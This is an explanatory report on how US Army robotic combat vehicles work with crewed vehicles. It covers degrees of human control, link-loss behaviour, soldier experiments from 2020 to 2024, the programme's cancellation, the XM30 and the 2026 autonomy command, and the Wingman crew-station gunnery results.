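# Robots and crewed combat vehicles: how the teaming works, how it is overseen and how it is tested

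## Crews, robots and payloads: how the work is divided

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) operates with nobody aboard. A person may drive it by radio, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. Several armies now want to pair UGVs with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, so that the robot reaches a minefield or an ambush first while the soldiers stay behind it under armour. The US Army calls a UGV meant for this work a robotic combat vehicle (RCV). The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the original plan, in which RCVs would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, controlled by operators riding in those vehicles.

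The operators ride in a control vehicle. Aliotta (2019), in *Army demos prototype manned fighting vehicle teamed with robotic combat vehicle platoon*, describes an early American one that combined sensors, display screens, drone video and radios and could operate two robots. The Army wanted those robots to look ahead, detect chemicals, find obstacles and fire on the enemy. Military Times reports that an Army simulation published in September 2026 again grouped two robotic combat vehicles with one control vehicle, and added aircraft.

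The division of work within the crew is less settled. In *Future of human-machine integration must bring right mix of robotic elements* (Aliotta, 2023), Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who then led the Army's combat vehicle modernisation team, described three possible arrangements. One soldier might control several robots, several soldiers might operate different parts of one robot, or a crew might switch between the two during a mission.

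A payload is the equipment a robot carries for a particular task, though makers also use the word for the weight a vehicle can carry. National Defense's *Army Giving Robotic Combat Vehicles More Firepower* (2021) lists payloads for destroying targets, bringing down drones and jamming enemy radios. Some payloads can be fitted to more than one kind of machine. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* describes a kit of sensors and software, shown in April 2026, that engineers had fitted to machines including a military vehicle and a robot dog.

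The phrase "collaborative robotics payload" appears to have no official definition. Here it means either a payload on a robot that works with a crewed vehicle, such as a jammer on an RCV, or a small robot that the crewed vehicle carries and releases as its own payload. El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026) describes an example of the second, in which a Bradley, the Army's tracked infantry fighting vehicle, carries five robots of about 27 kg each. Human operators direct the group, although the maker claims the robots have a good deal of autonomy.

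### Autonomy, function by function

The label "autonomous" is too broad to describe a whole robot usefully. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) states that no uncrewed system is fully autonomous, and it treats autonomy as something people grant to each function separately. On a combat UGV, the functions that matter most are driving, sensing and using the payload. A robot with a machine gun might drive itself along a track while its software marks shapes that could be vehicles, but the gun might stay locked until a soldier approves the shot.

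The guide describes three degrees of autonomy for any one function. With a human in the loop, the machine carries out an important decision only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead, but a person can stop it. With the human outside the loop, the machine completes the task without needing anyone to intervene.

"In the loop" is wider than it sounds. The guide counts a person who approves a set of targets in advance, as well as one who approves each target at the moment of firing. Two armed robots could both have a human in the loop and leave their operators knowing very different amounts when the gun fires. (American policy on autonomous weapons has legal definitions of its own, and the guide relies on the 2012 version of that policy, which the Pentagon has since replaced.)

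Commanders can also switch autonomous behaviours on and off after deployment without reprogramming the machine, which the guide calls "flexible autonomy". For instance, they can switch off a function that its operators no longer trust. Every new combination of functions needs its own safety check, because switching one off may remove a protection that another relied on.

### From remote driving to a delegated task

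The control modes run from constant human effort to very little. A single mission can use several of them.

| Mode | What the person does | What the machine does | What a lost link takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers, brakes and aims continuously | Carries out each command | All control |
| Waypoint driving | Marks points or a destination on a map | Finds its way between them | The chance to change the route |
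| Supervised autonomy | Watches and intervenes if needed | Carries out the task | The supervision |
| Delegated task | Sets a goal, an area and limits | Chooses how to reach the goal | Reports, and any order to stop |

In teleoperation, a soldier drives the robot by watching its video, but both the video and the soldier's commands arrive late. A hypothetical vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers about 11 m each second. If the two delays total half a second, they add about 5.6 m to the distance it travels before stopping for a rock, on top of the distance covered while the operator reacts and the vehicle brakes. The added distance grows in proportion to speed. New Atlas' *Robotic Ripsaw M1 built to scout and draw fire for US Marines* reports a top speed of 85 km/h for one maker's robot scout, at which the same delay would add nearly 12 m.

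In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. As the delay grew, they slowed down but still followed the path less accurately. The first statistically significant drop in speed came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial with a road vehicle in which the network and the steering system together could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. The team considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

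Software can partly compensate for the effects of speed and delay on remote driving. In tests on a small vehicle moving at about walking pace or slower, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) found that errors grew with both speed and delay, but stayed much smaller when software helped regulate the driving. Without that help, drivers could not keep to their lane as speed and delay rose. None of these experiments tested an armoured vehicle on rough ground under fire, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular RCV speed limit.

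Waypoint driving removes the delay from steering. On an older Army test robot described by AFCEA, a military communications association, the operator typed in coordinates without considering what lay between them, and the robot added obstacles missing from its map as it met them. Newer controls need less input from the operator. In Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026), Bill Sheehy of the arms company BAE Systems says he had expected to plot waypoints laboriously, but the software firm Forterra showed him a vehicle that goes where the user touches the screen. BAE had not yet demonstrated the troop carrier he was describing, and he said it was not yet fully autonomous.

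Under supervised autonomy, the operator watches for trouble instead of directing each movement, which in principle lets one soldier look after several robots. There is still a delay, because the supervisor has to notice a problem before pressing stop, and the stop command crosses the same radio link as a steering command would. The U.S. Department of Defense guide therefore calls for operators to know at every phase of a mission when autonomous behaviour is in use. It also calls for an abort function separate from the AI software, and suggests giving it a separate command pathway, so that one fault cannot disable both the software and the abort function.

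Once a task is delegated to a robot, people no longer do most of the monitoring. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives two examples at opposite ends of the scale. One is an order to find the enemy within a defined area, and the other is an order to find and destroy targets within a defined area where there are no civilians. In both, responsibility stays with the commander who gave the order. Much of the safety of such an order depends on its limits, which can cover more than area. The guide also recommends limiting how long a function may run and how far it may influence the vehicle's movement, with simple, checkable software enforcing these limits where no person can.

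In an analysis summarised by Military Times, retired Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester argue that a brigade cannot use robots in large numbers if each one needs a soldier at the controls all the time. They expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, and eventually to commanding formations of them. They concede that most of Ukraine's ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy.

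### Why the ground is harder than the air

A drone at a few hundred metres has mostly empty space around it and a fairly clear line to its operator's antenna, but a ground robot has neither. Its cameras sit perhaps two metres up, where tall grass hides a ditch and a bush can look like a boulder. A heavy robot may get stuck in mud that a light one can cross. Sheehy told Defense Daily that a driver slows a wheeled vehicle for a bend but applies power to pivot a heavy tracked one, and that the autonomous software did not account for this at first.

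The ground also blocks radio. High-capacity links work best along a line of sight, so a hill, building or cutting can break the link after a vehicle moves only a few metres.

Robots must also operate around people, since friendly infantry walk beside the vehicles they fight with and civilians use the same roads. A robot that treats a person as just another obstacle may pass far too close, so the U.S. Department of Defense guide calls for uncrewed systems to be able to distinguish people from obstacles. In one of its examples, civilians have strayed into a convoy of robots, and the operator needs enough time to regain control. However, ground vehicles have an advantage over aircraft because they can usually stop without crashing.

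### When the link fails

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. People must therefore decide a robot's link-loss behaviour, meaning what it does when it loses its connection, before it leaves.

Suppose a crew sends a robot scout over a ridge at 40 km/h while the control vehicle waits on the near side. As the robot starts down the far slope, the hill comes between the two antennas and the video freezes. The robot first has to recognise that it has lost contact. A patent, *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, describes one common sign, the absence of a regular "heartbeat" signal from the control station. The U.S. Department of Defense guide advises that after a preset time without contact the robot should go into a safe state,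 and that the control station should alert the operator immediately. If the preset time is too short, every brief dropout halts the mission; if it is two seconds, this scout travels another 22 m before it reacts. The robot's designers then have four main choices.

If the scout loses its link, it can stop. This limits what it can do unwatched, but it doesn't restore contact, and it leaves the scout on a slope in view of whatever it went to find. Soldiers may have to expose themselves to fetch it. The scout must also stay still once it has stopped. The guide's examples of mishaps include a UGV that loses its link, keeps rolling down a slope and hits people or other vehicles.

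A robot that loses its signal can retrace its path until the signal returns. In the patent's version, the robot records its recent commands and carries them out in reverse, starting with the latest. The robot was in contact a moment ago, so a short reversal should often be enough. But if the wheels slip, as they might on a wet slope, the robot may not come back the way it went. Another vehicle may also have moved in behind it.

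The robot can return to a meeting point chosen in advance. The guide describes a UGV that drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. This requires software that can drive the robot without an operator, which a purely teleoperated robot lacks. The returning robot could also lead an enemy back to the crew, or a large vehicle could drive unexpectedly through friendly troops.

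A robot that loses contact with its crew can also continue and report when contact resumes. The crew may want this if they knew that a ridge would block the signal. According to the guide, machines should distinguish planned silence from unexpected silence. Until contact resumes, however, nobody can stop the robot, and the crew's information about the far slope becomes increasingly out of date.

Robots that quickly restore a lost link may still fail to finish the mission, as Ulam and Arkin showed in *When Good Comms Go Bad*, using a 2004 simulation of robots crossing two urban training sites. In teams of two that did not try to recover the link, 95% of the robots reached their goals and contact took 140 time steps to return. When both robots retraced their paths, contact returned in 80 steps but only 34% arrived, because they would regain the signal, set off again and lose it at the same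 obstacle. Robots that moved towards their partner's last known position did best, with 98% arriving and contact returning in 69 steps. The study measured arrival, ground covered and recovery time but did not account for harm that an unwatched robot might do on the way, so the good result for robots that carried on without contact is weak evidence for letting an armed robot do the same.

A robot that loses contact needs separate rules for driving and for using its payload. A scout could sensibly drive itself home while its weapon stays locked. The U.S. Department of Defense guide advises that an armed machine with communications trouble should not select and attack targets that no person had already chosen, and that earlier approvals should expire after a time suited to the mission. Without an expiry time, an approval a soldier gave when only enemy vehicles were on the far slope would still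 be valid after an ambulance arrived there.

### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to a remotely driven scout and to a group of small robots released from a Bradley.

The division of work has to specify separately what the machine may do alone in driving, sensing and operating the payload, both when the link works and when it is broken.

A stop button's usefulness depends on how clearly the picture shows a soldier when to press it, how long the command takes to reach the robot and how likely it is to arrive.

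Evidence that the machine keeps to its limits can come from a maker's description, a demonstration on a chosen route or a measured trial with ordinary soldiers. These are very different grounds for confidence, and a result from one kind of terrain or radio link may not apply to another.

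## The US Army's robotic combat vehicle experiments, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024 the US Army repeatedly lent robotic combat vehicles to ordinary soldiers to find out whether they could use them in combat. As far as the published accounts show, the soldiers drove the robots mostly by remote control. The trials grew from a single platoon to a company-sized cavalry troop, and from gunnery and scouting exercises to mock battles against other soldiers. The Army stopped the programme in 2025, before any unit had received a production vehicle.

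### Fort Carson, 2020

For about a month from early July 2020, scouts of the 4th Infantry Division worked with two crewed vehicles and four robots at Fort Carson, Colorado. The Army had no finished robotic combat vehicles, so the robots were stand-ins based on the M113, a tracked troop carrier, as Roque (2020) reported. Each robot had a 7.62 mm machine gun and cameras covering every direction. The crewed control vehicles were modified Bradleys with touchscreens and a 25 mm gun in a remotely operated turret, according to Aerotech News.

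Six soldiers rode in each control vehicle. Military Times describes a team of two for each robot, so two robots would need four operators, leaving two soldiers to drive and fight the Bradley itself. The Army concluded that a two-person crew can move, shoot and communicate, but that technology must ease the mental load during long operations, according to *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), an Army article reprinted by MilitarySpot. One operator, Sergeant Scott Conklin, thought two people could handle the extra work, though he found the frantic pace of working with the all-round cameras difficult.

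Breaking Defense (2020) reported that, besides driving and shooting, operators were sending reports and trying to arrange the evacuation of casualties. The Army therefore considered adding an experienced sergeant to each group of four operators and two robots, to oversee them and deal with the rest of the unit. This would have reduced the operators' workload but raised the number of soldiers per robot from 2 to 2.5.

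The radio link limited how far ahead the robots could go. On flat ground they could work 1 to 2 km from their controllers, and Aerotech News gives 2 km as the maximum. Crews struggled to reach that distance in dense forest, and towns also weakened the link. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's combat vehicle modernisation team, told reporters that new radio waveforms were preserving the usual range in difficult terrain. That is hard to reconcile with the trouble in the forest, and the public accounts give no measured range for woods or streets.

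A robot driving at 40 km/h would cover 2 km in three minutes. Many anti-tank missiles have a range of more than 2 km, so a crew that far behind its robot gains some warning but can still be hit by weapons the robot finds. Coffman still considered the distance useful. He said that the platoons of a company rarely spread over 5 km, and that another 2 km would let a commander make decisions sooner.

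Terrain caused problems even where the radio worked. Sergeant Matthew Morris said that operators could not see far enough downward as a robot reached a steep slope, which put it at risk of overturning. A driver inside a vehicle can feel soft sand and shift to a lower gear, but the remote operators could not feel the ground. The sensors also could not tell a shallow puddle from one 8 feet (2.4 m) deep. This is a problem for self-driving software as well as for remote drivers, because a camera or laser that detects only the water's surface cannot measure the depth.

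Military Times reported that the robots still needed improvements, including recognition of moving targets in place of "stationary-only firing". The phrase probably means that they could engage only stationary targets. They may also have had trouble firing on the move, since the Army later said it had yet to properly develop stabilised sensors and weapons, which stay on target while the vehicle pitches and rolls.

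When reporters asked about weapon safety, Coffman said the guns were made for robot control, so an enemy who climbed aboard could not take or fire one. He said the guns could also clear their own jams. Neither feature would prevent a gun from firing without an order or determine what it does when the link drops. He was firmer about the division of work, saying the Army wanted "very specific rules" for what the machine would and would not do, with people in charge.

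Coffman called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional", but he gave no detection rate, false alarm count or comparison with crewed scouts. Defense Daily reported that he praised the map interface and the software that connected the vehicles, which had worked better than his team expected. He also told Roque that the experiment was "100% successful because we learned", but almost any result would have met that standard.

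Afterwards the Army named three technologies that had to mature before the robots could usefully extend a unit's reach: stabilised sensors and weapons, a dependable control link, and autonomous movement.

### Jammers and a crowded network, 2021

In the spring of 2021, Army engineers tested the radio link at a base in New Jersey. They mounted radios on moving vehicles, drove them through open, urban and wooded ground, and simulated electronic attacks on them. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) reports a promising result with directional antennas, which strengthened the signal towards friendly vehicles and reduced the effect of jammers. The article gives no distances, data rates or jamming strengths, so it doesn't show how much of the lost range the antennas could recover.

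Directional antennas probably help a robot receive commands more than they help the control vehicle receive video. A robot scouting ahead points its antenna back at the control vehicle, away from the enemy, so it should receive commands fairly well. The control vehicle points its antenna forward at the robot, and often toward the enemy's jammer as well. The crew could therefore lose the video while the robot still receives the order to stop.

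That September, robots joined a full mock battle for the first time. Breaking Defense's *In first, Army soldiers fight with, and against, robotic vehicles in training* describes a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where a resident battalion plays the enemy for visiting units. The battalion received two eight-wheeled robots, again stand-ins for the RCV, to use against a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division.

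The battalion sent a robot down a road to draw fire. When the visiting soldiers shot at it, they revealed their positions, and the battalion could direct artillery or mortars at them. This is close to the job the Army intended for the RCV, and the robot had to do little more than drive along a route and be a convincing target. The robots also denied the visitors a helicopter landing zone.

In another mission, two robots and five operators blocked a road junction. Major Cory Wallace, who led the RCV work in the modernisation team, said the task would otherwise have taken a platoon of about 36 soldiers, whom the battalion could now send elsewhere. His comparison includes only the robots' operators, but somebody also has to recover a robot that breaks down, and Wallace himself said that soldiers in combat would have no time to attach a tow bar. The comparison also holds only if the commander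 just needs the junction blocked. In other missions, the platoon might also have to search buildings or take prisoners there.

The network became congested. Earlier tests had put a platoon's or a company's radio traffic on it, but this time a brigade and a battalion were transmitting on the same battlefield. Wallace would not give details, but he expected the connection between robot and operator to be the "limiting factor" in combat. Friendly radio traffic can therefore cause a robot's link to fail even without a hill or a jammer blocking it, and a trial with one platoon on an empty range is unlikely to reveal this problem.

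Soldiers of the 101st delayed a mission by three hours because they heard a small drone hovering on a tether above one of the robots and thought an enemy drone was searching the area. Nobody had planned this effect. It helped the robots' side, but the same noise would give away a robot meant to watch quietly. Wallace wanted future RCVs to run on batteries while observing, because a generator is loud and hot.

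### Fort Hood, 2022

The second large soldier experiment was due at Fort Hood, Texas, in the last quarter of 2021 but took place in the summer of 2022. It was three times the size of the first, with six control vehicles and twelve robots in four platoons. MilitarySpot describes soldiers of the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry, scouting and guarding against an opposing force from another cavalry regiment, in heat and dust. The robots included light and medium RCV prototypes, whereas the first experiment had used only converted troop carriers.

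These robots used the Robotic Technology Kernel, the Army's own library of driving software, which allows different levels of autonomy. Wallace said the experiment was meant "to expose the vulnerabilities" of the prototypes so that the Army could fix them before fielding a final version, perhaps in 2028. The article doesn't identify any vulnerabilities that the soldiers found, or report how far any robot drove without help or how often a soldier had to take over.

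The article's evidence on the soldiers' views is second-hand. A specialist who maintained the robots' network said he was hearing that soldiers were starting to feel comfortable using robots for risky scouting, and that they talked about sending one robot on a mission and freeing crew members for less dangerous work. The engineers had not yet analysed the feedback when the article appeared. The article is therefore a good source on the experiment's size and aims, but a poor one on how well the robots performed.

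### Two control vehicles, then three, in 2024

From Fort Carson onwards, the main experiments had paired one control vehicle with two robots. In July 2024 a troop of the same cavalry squadron tried this again with a platoon that ran four robots from two control vehicles on scouting and security missions. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who headed the Army's Armor School, said the platoon turned out to need a third control vehicle. It had three that September for a rotation at the National Training Center in the California desert. His account comes from an Army article that DVIDS, the US military's media service, published that autumn.

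Chalfont attributed the trouble to radio nets (groups of radios sharing a channel) and reporting. The platoon needed the extra vehicle to operate across different nets, and it had to learn better ways of talking among its own crews while also reporting to the company commander. Chalfont did not mention driving or payload control as a cause. They may still have contributed, since people busy steering have less attention for the radio, but the article includes no workload measurements that could separate their effects from those of the communication problems.

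This was much the same complaint as in 2020, when operators were sending reports and arranging evacuations as well as running the robots. The Army responded then by considering an extra sergeant, and four years later it added an armoured vehicle. If the control vehicles still carried six soldiers each, as at Fort Carson, the change raised the number of people needed for four robots from 12 to 18. It also put another crew on the battlefield, although the robots were meant to reduce the number of soldiers exposed to danger.

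A third vehicle may have solved the problem, but the published account doesn't establish this. It gives no reporting times or mission results for either exercise, and the September rotation may also have differed in its terrain and opponents. A September 2026 simulation that grouped two robots with one control vehicle offers some contrary evidence. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the 13 soldiers taking part rated their workload as stable while missions grew more complex. But a crew can feel comfortable in a two-week simulation and still fall behind on its reports when a real brigade fills the radio channels.

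Other officers quoted by DVIDS said much work remained. In some cases the Army still needed two soldiers for each robot, the same ratio as in 2020, although it wanted one soldier to control many. It did not yet know whether RCVs could keep pace with a brigade. One project manager expected the experiments to lead eventually to a full operational test, with ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions. No such test of the RCV appears in the public record.

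### No independent evaluation in public

In 2020 Aerotech News reported that a third party would assess the crews, the robots and the experiment as a whole, and that the Army's senior leaders would hear the findings. No such assessment of the Fort Carson experiment or the later trials appears to be public. Nearly everything known about these trials comes from Army articles and from interviews with officials running the programme or soldiers the Army made available.

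The main exception is a conference paper, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022), which examines how the Fort Carson crews performed in live-fire gunnery and how to measure trust within those crews. It is research rather than publicity, but the researchers worked for the Army's own laboratory, so it was not the outside check that the Army had promised.

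Congress's auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Army's report on a related programme, the planned replacement for the Bradley, lacked the details of methods and data that a reader would need to judge whether its analyses were valid. The press accounts of the robot trials have the same weakness. They are most believable where officials admit failures, such as the forest, the puddles and the missing third vehicle, because the officials had little reason to invent those.

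### The end of the RCV programme

The Army originally planned three sizes of robot, from an expendable light vehicle of up to 10 tons to a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons that was supposed to survive as well as a crewed tank. In 2023 it concentrated on the light version, and in 2024 it settled on a single chassis for every role, which four companies or teams competed to build. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army intended to choose one of them around March 2025 and to equip the first unit in fiscal year 2028.

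On 1 May 2025 the Army's two leaders announced a broad reorganisation in *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025), promising to cancel programmes that were "dated, late-to-need, overpriced, or difficult-to-maintain". The letter names several aircraft and trucks that the Army would stop buying, but not the RCV. Although it is the most authoritative document on the cuts, it does not prove that they covered the robots.

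Two senior defence officials confirmed to journalists that the Army had cancelled the RCV's development, according to Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. According to reports collected by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Army still wanted robotic combat vehicles but did not want to depend on one supplier and "pay almost $3 million per copy". It preferred to let several companies offer robots and to look for the best software separately. CRS interpreted this to mean that the Army had not given up on such robots and was looking for a cheaper way to get them.

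Software may have contributed to the decision, although the reported explanations concern price and competition. Companies had complained that the Army was assembling its robot piece by piece and was too attached to its own Robotic Technology Kernel. Army officials conceded that the kernel was not ready and that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited kinds of mission. After an assessment of off-road driving software in June 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, said that industry was "nowhere near" where people imagined. According to Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025), he explained that the evaluations up to then had used trails and unimproved roads and were not truly off-road.

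A successor appeared within months. *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, published by the conference organiser IDGA, describes an effort to adapt commercial robotic vehicles at no more than $650,000 each, less than a quarter of the price the Army had objected to. A robot at that price is easier to risk on a mission like the one the infantry tried in Louisiana, where the robot was used to draw fire. It would probably have less armour and fewer sensors, though, and the operators at Fort Carson had wanted more sensing.

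### Human-machine formations without the RCV

The Army then put more of its effort into driving software that could work on many vehicles. In the summer of 2025 it gave Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI contracts worth $15.5 million to make its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, drive itself. Soldiers were to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Overland's work grew out of RACER, a Pentagon research programme on fast off-road driving.

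The Army also had a wider plan for what it calls human-machine integrated formations, units that combine soldiers with air and ground robots. Early in 2025, before the cuts, Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reported that an Army rapid-development office intended to field the first such platoon in fiscal 2027. Armoured and infantry versions would both send machines to make first contact with the enemy. The Army's 2026 budget papers show that it still planned to fund the concept, through an "Autonomy Formation" effort for both kinds of unit, but they do not confirm the platoon or its date.

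### The XM30 and its optional crew

A crewed combat vehicle can also be designed to operate without a crew. The XM30, intended to replace the Bradley, began as the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026) defines optional manning as the ability to carry out remotely controlled operations with no crew inside, so the vehicle does not have to be able to fight by itself. The commander would decide when to operate it remotely.

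An empty XM30 would therefore need an operator, a working radio link and a picture good enough to drive by, just as the Fort Carson robots did. It would also be much more expensive to lose. In 2021 the Army was planning for the vehicle to control RCVs in towns and rough terrain as well, which would have made it the successor to the modified Bradleys used in the experiments.

General Dynamics, with the Wolf, and American Rheinmetall, with a version of its Lynx, are competing to build the XM30, the Army's replacement for the Bradley. The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers* describes vehicles of about 50 tons, each with a 50 mm gun and a crew of two, compared with the Bradley's three. The smaller crew makes the 2020 workload finding from Fort Carson relevant. Two people could fight their vehicle there, but the Army doubted that they could keep it up for long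 without better technology, and directing robots would add to a two-person crew's work.

In February 2026 Army leaders declined to sign the paperwork that would have completed the programme's move into full engineering development, because they wanted to keep other designs open. The Army later chose a faster prototyping route, and Feickert and Holcombe report in *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* that it expects to choose a company by June 2027. However, a general responsible for the purchase has said that the Army might choose neither company if the tests produce no clear winner.

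The test plan has changed too. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division would receive two platoons of XM30s at Fort Hood and take them to the National Training Center through March 2027. By mid-October both companies said the visit to the training centre had been cancelled, and that each would instead deliver seven prototypes to Fort Hood for evaluations that could end in February or March.

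In Defense Daily's *GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November*, Geoff Norman, General Dynamics' director of strategy, said the company had delivered three XM30 prototypes to Fort Hood, where Army testers were checking their safety before soldiers could use them. He expected soldiers to begin using them between late November and December, with mock battles and live firing to follow. No later report confirms that they have started.

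These trials could show whether a crew of two can fight with the XM30 for several days, but they may show much less about how it operates with no one aboard. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the plan refers to soldiers "shooting, moving and communicating" and does not mention driving the vehicle without a crew.

### The 2026 reorganisation

On 1 October 2026 Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. The day before, the defence secretary had announced a separate command for autonomous warfare across all the armed forces. Army Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Telle left FASCOM's leader, location and starting date open in his memo, but told the Army to give priority to buying and fielding several types of autonomous system by fiscal 2028. These include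 combat vehicles, mine-breaching systems and robots that work beside crewed vehicles.

Fiscal 2028 is also the year the Army had meant to field the RCV. The new order covers far more kinds of machine in less time, but it creates a single office with authority over buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The RCV had no such office, and companies had complained that nobody explained how its chassis, payloads, radios and software would fit together. Telle also told the Army to work out how to include such systems in existing armour and engineer units, among others, and to add drone and robotics specialists where applicable. A platoon with its own robotics technician might have less trouble keeping its machines running, though it would still have to manage its radio nets.

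Twelve days after the memo, the Army's acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, turned an existing headquarters into FASCOM. The new command takes in previously separate research and experimentation bodies, and its first task is to develop autonomous units with the Army's five corps. According to MeriTalk, III Corps will evaluate an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company, V Corps will experiment with a breaching company, and others will test artillery, boats and aircraft.

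Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports that the Army recently closed an experimental 600-member drone battalion in Europe less than a year after creating it. Members of both parties in Congress questioned how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine, and its commander in Europe replied that it preferred to spread drones across all its units. The III Corps company, by contrast, will concentrate robots in one unit, at least for the trial.

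The cavalry practised reconnaissance with robots in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so III Corps has earlier work to build on. A company is also large enough to produce the congestion that the single-platoon trials could miss. MeriTalk does not give the number of robots, control vehicles or soldiers, or list the functions that the robots will perform alone. If the company keeps the ratio that the cavalry reached in September 2024, it will need three crewed control vehicles for every four robots.

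## Crew stations and what soldier studies found about them

Four robots may need two control vehicles or three, depending partly on how much attention each robot requires from its operators. The most detailed public evidence comes from Wingman, an Army project that began in 2014 and paired one crewed vehicle with one armed robot. The system is now old, but its engineers published what the operators saw, how well they shot and what broke. Public accounts of the later robot trials include very little of this information.

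### Inside the control vehicle

Five people rode in the Wingman control vehicle. One drove it, another searched for targets through a long-range sight with a laser rangefinder, and the vehicle commander directed the crew. Of the other two, one drove the robot and one operated its machine gun. The commander and the two robot operators each had a touchscreen.

The screens combined a map with live video. The map was an aerial photograph showing both vehicles, the robot's planned route and the area each sensor could see. The video showed where each camera was pointing, and urgent alerts appeared at the top of the screen. *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a red diamond on the map meant a hostile target, a blue square meant a friendly one and a yellow cloverleaf meant something not yet identified. On the gunner's video, software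 drew red boxes around possible targets.

To attack a target, the crew member at the long-range sight measured its distance with the laser, which placed a symbol on the map. The commander then labelled the symbol as friendly or hostile. The robot's driver moved it to a firing position with a gamepad or by touching waypoints on the map, and the gunner aimed. Software could keep the gun on a target the gunner had selected and adjust the aim for distance, but the commander had to authorise the shot and the gunner had to pull the trigger.

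To label a target, the commander had to go through several menus and button presses. Crews complained that this slowed them down, and asked that the person at the long-range sight be able to label the target when measuring its distance. They also disliked a threat list that reordered itself during an engagement. A commander who glances away from such a list may look back to find a different target in the same place.

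Crew members may also need to hand control of the robot to one another, for example if the gunner is wounded. All three could watch the gunner's video, but for safety only the gunner could turn the weapon, which prevented two people from sending it conflicting commands. However, the gun controls worked from only one seat, so someone would have had to get out of the vehicle to replace the gunner. The crews asked for controls that could move to another station. For a safe handover, the new operator would also need to know whether the gun was loaded and armed, which targets the commander had approved and whether the link was working.

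### Gunnery with a soldier crew and a marine crew

In October 2018, four soldiers and four marines became the first military crews to operate Wingman, during a four-day exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the exercise. The soldiers were cavalry scouts who had already passed a gunnery test of this kind, and the marines were machine-gun instructors. An engineer drove the control vehicle for both crews.

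The crews first had classroom lessons and practised on a tabletop simulator that ran the robot's own software. On the range, they did runs with live rounds, with blanks and without ammunition. Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points. Targets appeared for 50 seconds, and evaluators scored the crew's shooting, speed and communication and deducted points for safety violations.

| Run | Soldiers: points out of 700 (engagements passed) | Marines: points out of 700 (engagements passed) |
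|---|---|---|
| 22 October, dry | 519 (4) | 477 (3) |
| 23 October, live | 306 (3) | 178 (2) |
| 24 October, blanks | 655 (7) | 543 (5) |
| 24 October, first dry run | 672 (7) | 516 (4) |
| 24 October, second dry run | 683 (7) | 601 (6) |
| 25 October, dry | 677 (7) | 579 (6) |
| 25 October, live | 563 (4) | 327 (2) |

Both crews improved with practice but scored much lower with live ammunition. On the last day, the soldiers' score fell from 677 to 563 and the marines' from 579 to 327. This was partly because dry runs could not record misses, and their timing depended on the commander's own judgement of when the crew had dealt with a target.

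The weapon was also unreliable. In the soldiers' last live run, the view jumped three times while the gunner was pulling the trigger, and the gun once fired so high that the engagement ended in a ceasefire. In the marines' last live run, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the "safety" switch. Schaefer and colleagues list this as a technical error without explaining it. The live scores therefore reflect the gun's faults as well as the crew's skill, so they can't be used to determine how well the same people would have shot with a reliable gun.

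The engineers, who knew the system well, scored 556 in their live demonstration and passed five of the seven engagements. The soldiers scored slightly higher after four days, but their task was easier in one respect. An Army safety memo restricted live firing on the move, so the engineers chocked the robot's wheels whenever the gun was loaded. The crews said most real engagements would involve shooting on the move, which their live runs did not test.

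With only one crew from each service, the gap between the soldiers and marines could come from their backgrounds, from the faults each crew happened to encounter or from how well four particular people worked together.

### Faults and missing information

The engineers recorded at least one problem in 13 of the 14 runs. Some were ordinary coordination mistakes. In one run, the commander told the robot's driver to park where the gunner could not turn the weapon far enough to the left. In another, the driver reversed the robot with its controls set to high sensitivity and nearly hit a safety vehicle.

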